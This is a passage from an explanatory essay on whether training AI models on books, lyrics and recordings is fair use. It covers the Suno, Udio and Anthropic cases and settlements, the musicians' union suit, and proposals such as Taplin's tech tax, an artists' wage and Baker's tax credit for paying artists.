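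The Department of Justice (2026), by contrast, sided with OpenAI in a September 1 brief to the New York court hearing the cases against the company. It focused on *The New York Times*' claims but said its reasoning also covered those of book authors. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026), the department called Chhabria's treatment of market harm "deeply flawed" and pointed out that people use language models to create. It also warned that a ruling against OpenAI would weaken American competitiveness and national security. Those may be good reasons for Congress to pass a law, but they have little to do with whether a chatbot replaces a newspaper. Neither the brief nor the Copyright Office's report binds the judge.

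The copyright scholar Matthew Sag notes that the department separates training from any infringing output that a model later produces. The *Times* could therefore still sue when ChatGPT reproduces its articles, but a songwriter whose problem is dilution would have no claim, because the training would be lawful and the competing songs don't copy anyone's work. The *Times* wants the judge to follow the Supreme Court and the New York appeals court instead of the recent trial court rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). This could help or hurt the *Times*, since those precedents include both *Warhol* and *Authors Guild v. Google*.

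Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, goes further than the department. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, he calls the Copyright Office's position unconstitutional. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to promote progress, and Lee argues that technological progress should count as much as creative progress. He objects to treating new works as a legal harm simply because they belong to the same genre as the training material. Copyright has never given anyone control over a genre such as romance novels or country music, but the owners of old country songs would gain some control if a judge could hold a new song against a developer because it competes with theirs.

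This is the best argument against dilution, but rights holders can answer it. Courts consider market harm only when someone has copied a work, as the developer has, and claims fair use. A songwriter who grows up on country radio and writes a rival song hasn't copied anything in the legal sense, so they don't need that defense. On that view, counting dilution as harm gives nobody control over a genre, because a developer that licensed its training material could release as many country songs as it liked.

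The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers it dangerous to distinguish between a person and a machine. It describes training as learning from existing works and says that rights holders should not be able to restrict learning "by anyone." EFF has filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the song lyrics case. The comparison between training and human learning works well for grammar, chord progressions and other things nobody owns, but less well for the complete copies that a developer makes and stores in the process, which copyright regulates.

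Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, also attacks the comparison with Google's book index in her article *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*. AI companies often say that training extracts only facts about works, such as how often one word follows another, and that nobody owns facts. Charlesworth answers that a model takes in the expression itself, each author's words in their original order, and that this expression makes the model valuable. AI developers want good writing for its quality, whereas Google's index told people where a phrase appeared and would have worked as well on badly written books.

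Her argument is stronger on why developers copy works than on what the model retains. Most of what it retains comes from so many works, with so little from each, that no author could identify their share. The exceptions are memorized passages, which matter a great deal in music.

A developer could also argue that copying any one artist's songs harmed nobody, since the model would have been almost the same without them. But the Supreme Court has held that judges must consider what would happen if the same kind of copying became widespread. A plaintiff can therefore point to the combined effect of training on everyone's work, which is the only scale at which an argument about dilution makes sense.

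### Evidence that AI displaces creative work

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they lacked evidence of market harm, so later plaintiffs need to provide it. The best measurements so far come from online freelance marketplaces, and they show losses.

Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), studied more than a million job posts on a large freelancing platform. They compared posts for work a language model could do, such as writing and coding, with posts for work it could not easily do at the time, such as audio and video services. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, the first group of posts had fallen 21 percent relative to the second. After image generators appeared, posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell 17 percent.

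Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), followed individual freelancers on another platform, Upwork. After ChatGPT arrived, writers and editors got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month, and their monthly earnings fell about 5 percent compared with freelancers in less exposed fields. A record of excellent work did not protect freelancers from these losses, which counts against Taplin's expectation that talent will keep artists safe.

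Both studies cover the months after ChatGPT's release, and models have improved greatly since. They also concern people who write and design to order, and the first used audio work as its unaffected comparison group, so neither is evidence about musicians. To defeat fair use, an author also has to connect the harm to the copying. A fall in demand for copywriters doesn't do this, because a chatbot trained entirely on licensed text would presumably have taken many of the same jobs.

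Evidence from a marketplace for stock images comes closer to showing dilution. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam found that after the site admitted AI images, the total number of images for sale rose steeply and the number made without AI fell. But buyers bought more images than before. A judge could read these results as harm to artists or as the public benefit that fair use is supposed to encourage.

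For music, the figure that campaigners quote most is a forecast that 24 percent of music creators' revenue would be "at risk" by 2028. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, commissioned it from the consulting firm PMP Strategy in 2024. The forecast depends on assumptions about how much AI music people will use. The firm expected AI music to bring in about 20 percent of streaming revenue by 2028, and about 60 percent of the revenue of music libraries, which sell background tracks for films and advertisements. Reaching the streaming figure from Deezer's 0.5 percent in late 2025 would take roughly a fortyfold increase in three years. That could happen, but no one has measured it. The library figure is easier to believe, since those clients mostly want music that is good enough.

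Interested parties are paying for some of the research that judges may rely on. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says that the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study in the fall of 2026 after the court granted OpenAI's motion. This is OpenAI's account, and the plaintiffs could also object to some studies.

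### Song lyrics and recordings

Lyrics raise a different fair use problem from novels because a model is much more likely to memorize a whole lyric, which is short and appears thousands of times online. Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over lyrics in 2023. Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop the training while the case went on. She wrote that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market when "the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled," as Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* reported. The same circularity troubled Chhabria.

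Both sides asked Lee in 2026 to decide the question without a trial. At a hearing on October 21, she seemed open to Anthropic's defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. These hearings are a poor basis for predicting her fair use ruling. On November 4, a judge dismissed the publishers' separate claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers can amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

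In November 2025 a Munich court took a firmer view, ruling against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German songwriters' society. *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), published on Lee's site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, summarizes the court as holding that lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models." The court took ChatGPT's ability to recite the lyrics as proof. If a model contains a copy of a song, distributing the model may infringe copyright even if training it was lawful. A week earlier, an English court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Stability AI's image generator, holding that the model was not itself an infringing copy. Neither country has a fair use doctrine like the American one, so these rulings matter in the United States mainly for their conclusions about the technology.

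No American court has yet ruled on whether training on recorded music is fair use. In June 2024, the major labels sued Suno, whose model makes complete songs from written descriptions. Suno has admitted in court that it trained on essentially all the music files of reasonable quality that it could reach on the open internet, so at least part of Taplin's factual claim is undisputed. The first suit covers about 560 recordings, and a second covers more than 60,000. On October 30, 2026, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it had decided fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

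The labels have better evidence of competition than the book authors did, because Suno sells music and little else, which makes it more like Ross than a general chatbot. But they face an unusual problem, because copyright in a recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, and the statute expressly permits anyone to make a new recording that imitates them. Suno can argue that Congress has therefore decided that soundalikes are fair competition. The labels can reply that Congress was thinking of musicians who play the part again, and that Suno copied the original recordings instead of hiring musicians.

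For a drummer like Levon Helm, this is the case to watch, though the plaintiff is Universal, which owns The Band's old label.

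## Laws, licenses and taxes that could pay artists

Taplin has made two proposals for AI. In a 2023 op-ed, he and Burnett called for new laws to protect human artistry. In March 2026 he told Scheer that a 2 percent tax on the net worth of the major technology companies could finance a public fund, like the one Alaska built from its oil, that would pay every American a dividend. His reason was that the companies' wealth "comes from our data," according to ScheerPost. No source shows Taplin endorsing a particular licensing scheme, consent rule or bill. The closest he comes is his praise for the Authors Guild's letter, which was a request to companies rather than a proposal for a law.

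Taplin didn't say what he meant by net worth. Suppose he meant market value, and suppose the companies are worth $20 trillion, roughly the combined value of the seven largest American technology companies at the end of 2025. Then:

*$20 trillion × 2% = $400 billion a year*

*$400 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,180 each*

If he meant net worth in the accounting sense (assets minus debts), the total and the dividend would both be about a tenth as large.

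The $1,180 figure also depends on the government paying out the tax as it comes in. Alaska instead invests its oil money and pays dividends from the returns. If an AI fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year and earned just enough to cover that, the first dividend would be about $47, rising to about $470 after ten years of $400 billion deposits. A company whose shares sell for 30 times its annual profit would owe 60 percent of that profit under the tax, on top of its existing taxes.

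The dividend gives artists nothing extra. A songwriter whose whole catalog was used to train a music model would get $1,180, the same as someone who has never written a song. Equal payments fit the idea that the companies grew rich on everybody's data, but they don't address Taplin's complaint that the companies took artists' work. A developer that licensed every song would owe the same tax as one that licensed none, so the tax gives developers no reason to ask permission. The proposal is also odd coming from Taplin, who argued in *The End of Reality* that a basic income can't make up for the loss of meaningful work.

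### What authors got from Anthropic

Artists' largest payout from an AI company so far came from a lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which a plaintiffs' lawyer called the largest known copyright recovery in history. The money is for the pirated books that Anthropic downloaded and stored, not for the training, which Judge Alsup had ruled lawful.

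Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of the payment per book. Lawyers' fees, expenses and other costs take about $122 million, which leaves $1.378 billion for the 440,490 claimed works, or $3,127 each. People claimed 91 percent of the eligible works, whereas by some estimates fewer than a tenth of eligible people take part in a typical class action.

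Most authors will receive less than $3,127. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the settlement divides the money for trade and university press books equally between author and publisher, which leaves the author about $1,560 to share with any co-authors. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to collect about $21 million. Many authors were furious about the equal split, though half is a larger share than they get from ordinary sales. Textbook authors do much worse, because their contracts may give them only 10 to 15 percent, according to The Next Web's *Authors say publishers want a cut of Anthropic's payout, the NYT reports*.

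The division also depends on who held the rights when Anthropic downloaded the book, in 2021 or 2022. An author who has regained the rights since then must still share the payment. April Henry, a mystery writer with 22 titles on the list, found that the claims website named HarperCollins as part-owner of her first novel, although the rights had returned to her in 2007. She uploaded a letter that proved this, and the website then assigned her the full amount. Henry expects around $25,000 in all, but few authors have 22 eligible books. The settlement also excludes books whose copyright nobody had registered, so some authors lost their payment because their publisher had neglected to file the paperwork.

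Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who led the suit, told Veltman that he was proud of the result but had turned down so much work during the case that he was "much poorer for this settlement." Andrea Bartz, another of the three, said AI companies were still trying to put authors out of a job. About a hundred authors and publishers opted out of the deal and sued separately, but for most people, suing on their own would cost far more than $1,560.

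### The labels' deals with Suno and Udio

Two of the three major labels now partner with Suno, its rival Udio or both, after suing the two companies in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. It announced a payment for past copying and new licenses for recordings and songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. Sony has not settled with either company.

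Udio's planned service would let subscribers make remixes, covers and new songs. Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio* reported that the service would use the voices and compositions of artists and songwriters "who choose to participate," and that Udio would credit and pay them. Users would start by picking an artist and a recording, and the results would stay inside the app, which the industry calls a walled garden. Payment would be fairly simple because Udio would know which song a subscriber had chosen to remix. It is harder to work out whom to pay when someone asks a general music model for a sad country song, because nobody can say whose recordings produced the result.

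Suno makes general models of that kind. On September 9, 2026, it released its v6 models and retired the old ones, as it had promised Warner. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on data licensed from its partners and on signals about which songs users preferred, and had used nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Suno has not said which catalogs it used or how much of them. The partners also include BMG and the distributor Believe, whose artists can choose whether to take part. Constantin (2026) noted in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that the labels start getting paid now, while the artists must wait for a product that doesn't exist yet.

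In these deals, "opt in" can mean that an artist controls whether Udio or Suno trains on a recording, or only whether users can make new songs with the artist's voice. Universal lets its artists opt in or out of the training itself, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). In its announcement about Suno, Warner promised artists control over the use of their names, voices and compositions in new songs. It didn't mention recordings, so Warner could still license the ones it owns for training without asking the performers. Complete Music Update asked whether labels could sign up all their artists "unilaterally," which probably depends on each artist's contract.

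The companies have not published how they will divide the money. The day after Universal's announcement, the Music Artists Coalition asked for clarity about revenue splits and consent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. Azoff, the manager who complained about YouTube's "pittance" in 2016, was now questioning the labels that had been on his side against YouTube.

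### When the owner isn't the artist

Tiffany Red wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while she was signed to Universal. If an AI company trained on the song and Universal then settled, she asked Planet Money, "where's my cut?" Red can at least claim royalties as a songwriter. Many session musicians get a day's fee and no share of the record's sales, so a licensing deal could bring in millions without paying them anything.

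In June 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), sued Universal and two Warner labels over the deals with Suno and Udio. The suit relies on a clause about new uses of old recordings in the union's contract with the labels. If a label puts an album track in a film, for instance, it must pay the players what they would have earned under the union's film agreement for recording film music. The AFM's *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) says that AI training is also a new use, and that the labels paid the players nothing and refused to say which recordings they had licensed. The clause covers recordings made since January 1954, so it could apply to sessions from Levon Helm's youth.

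Universal answers that the clause sets no rate of its own and uses the rate in whichever union agreement covers the new use. No union agreement covers AI, so Universal says it owes nothing. The union replies that the contract's sampling rules supply a rate for at least part of the copying, and that the labels had to notify it in any case. Both sides' arguments appear in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. Universal's reading follows the wording closely, but it makes the clause useless when no agreement yet covers a new use, which is when musicians most need it. At a July hearing, Judge Edgardo Ramos asked the labels, "why shouldn't you pay the authors of that music?"

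Warner's lawyer responded to Ramos's question by saying that the two sides had once disagreed about whether any union agreement covered video games and foreign licensing, and had settled the matter in bargaining by adding clauses to the contract. If Ramos dismisses the case, the union will have to bargain for AI payments too. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that if he lets it proceed, the labels may have to disclose their confidential AI deals.

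Universal says its AI licenses ensure that "artists and songwriters" get paid. Both this claim and the union's allegations could be true, since a label can share the money with its stars but not with the musicians who played on their records.

On October 20, two weeks before contract talks were due to resume, the union began a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid. It wants musicians to be able to approve or refuse AI training on their performances, and to receive credit and a share of the licensing money. "The record labels cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry," the union's president, Tino Gagliardi, said in a statement quoted in Labor Heritage Foundation's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026). A right to refuse would be hard to apply to a recording with thirty string players, because one objector could block the other twenty-nine, a problem that sharing the money does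 not raise.

Film directors are in a similar position, although they receive residuals, which are payments for later showings and sales. According to The Trichordist, Christopher Nolan, speaking for the Directors Guild in November 2026, called on studios to protect their copyrights and said that they like to portray AI as a "Frankenstein's monster" so that nobody will hold them accountable for it. The musicians' experience suggests that directors should ask for more than copyright protection. The labels protected their copyrights by suing, but the union says its members got nothing from the settlements.

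Many states let people control the commercial use of their name, voice and likeness, and a performer's label doesn't automatically own that right. The Trichordist argues that a license for a recording is not a license for the person who plays on it. In September 2026 the songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists sued Suno on similar grounds. The right may help musicians whose names people type into a music generator. It will do little for a session drummer listeners have never heard of, and state laws generally don't protect a way of playing.

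### Voluntary licensing

Kupferschmid, who runs the Copyright Alliance, calls licensing the "backbone" of AI innovation. Under voluntary licensing, the AI company and the rights holder agree on a price. Unlike a tax such as Taplin's, this lets the rights holder refuse permission or limit it to certain uses. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told Veltman that an author might allow training but not chatbot-generated summaries or sequels.

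Suno's v6 supports Kupferschmid, since a company that once took nearly everything on the open internet now sells a model made without the two largest labels' catalogs. But v6 also shows how little bargaining power the owner of any one catalog has, because if Suno can do without Universal's music, it can certainly do without an independent singer's.

Kazi conceded that licensing deals are still rare because the big AI companies are fighting in court over training. A company that expects to win the right to train for free has little reason to buy a license, except for material it can't otherwise get. Voluntary licensing therefore depends on how the fair use cases are decided. Even if rights holders win, artists can refuse to license their work only if they own the copyright or have a contract that gives them that right.

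### A wage for artists

James Parker and Jake Goldenfein of Melbourne Law School argue in *Labor not property* (2025) that artists are making a mistake by fighting for copyright, because labels and licensing companies will keep most of the money. They doubted that the hostility between the labels and the AI companies would last, and Universal settled with Udio five weeks after they published.

Their best argument is about how to divide the fees. If a label pays by the number of recordings, a band with a few influential albums gets less than its many imitators. If it pays by streams, the ten most popular artists in the world would get about 36 percent, and Taylor Swift alone would get more than all jazz recordings combined. They also don't expect the fees to be large, because businesses want AI music mainly to avoid paying royalties. They report that most full-time musicians in Australia earn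 between $6,000 and $15,000 a year and that only 15 percent of that comes from streaming, so doubling a musician's streaming income would add between $900 and $2,250 a year.

Parker and Goldenfein propose treating art as labor and having a public body pay artists a fixed wage, funded partly by AI companies. France and Ireland already have special benefits for artists, and Norway gives some artists grants. Parker and Goldenfein also point to the Living Wage for Musicians Act, a bill in Congress that would create a new streaming royalty paid directly to performers. UMAW, the musicians' group behind the bill, says that only human artists should receive the money. The bill would help performers who have signed away all their copyrights, which no licensing deal does by itself, but it covers streaming rather than AI training.

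A wage would reach artists directly but would not let them refuse to have companies train on their work. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an artist. American labor law mostly protects employees, while most musicians work for themselves and could break antitrust law by agreeing on prices. A union contract is no guarantee either, since the AFM has had one with the labels for decades and still had to sue.

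### Baker's tax credit

In a 2023 article for CEPR, Dean Baker replied to Burnett and Taplin that stronger copyright enforcement would cost a lot and bring artists little. He noted that 10,000 unauthorized plays of a song do about $40 of damage at Spotify's average rate of 0.4 cents a play. Yet the law allows damages in the thousands of dollars, so websites remove material that may be legal.

Baker would give every adult a tax credit of $100 to $200 to spend on any creative worker or arts organization they like. His estimate assumes that 70 percent of adults use it:

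*250 million adults × 70% × $100 = $17.5 billion a year*

*250 million adults × 70% × $200 = $35 billion a year*

The larger sum is about twice what Americans spent on recorded music in 2024. To receive funding, artists would register with the tax authorities, much as charities do, and give up copyright. The government would check for fraud but would not judge the quality of their work. Baker says the rule would enforce itself, because a court would dismiss any infringement suit from someone on the public list of recipients.

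Stars would probably stay out, since their copyrights are worth more to them than the credit, leaving more for everyone else. A drummer who never owned a copyright would give up nothing by joining, but would still have to find people willing to name them. The scheme would also need a rule to stop two friends from registering as artists just to send each other $200.

The public would pay for the credit, while AI companies could train on the recipients' work for free, and the recipients could not refuse. Taplin's tax could fix the first problem. At a market value of $20 trillion, a rate of 0.175 percent would raise the full $35 billion, which is less than a tenth of what Taplin wants to collect. Neither man has proposed combining the two ideas, but doing so would make the technology companies fund the payments to artists.
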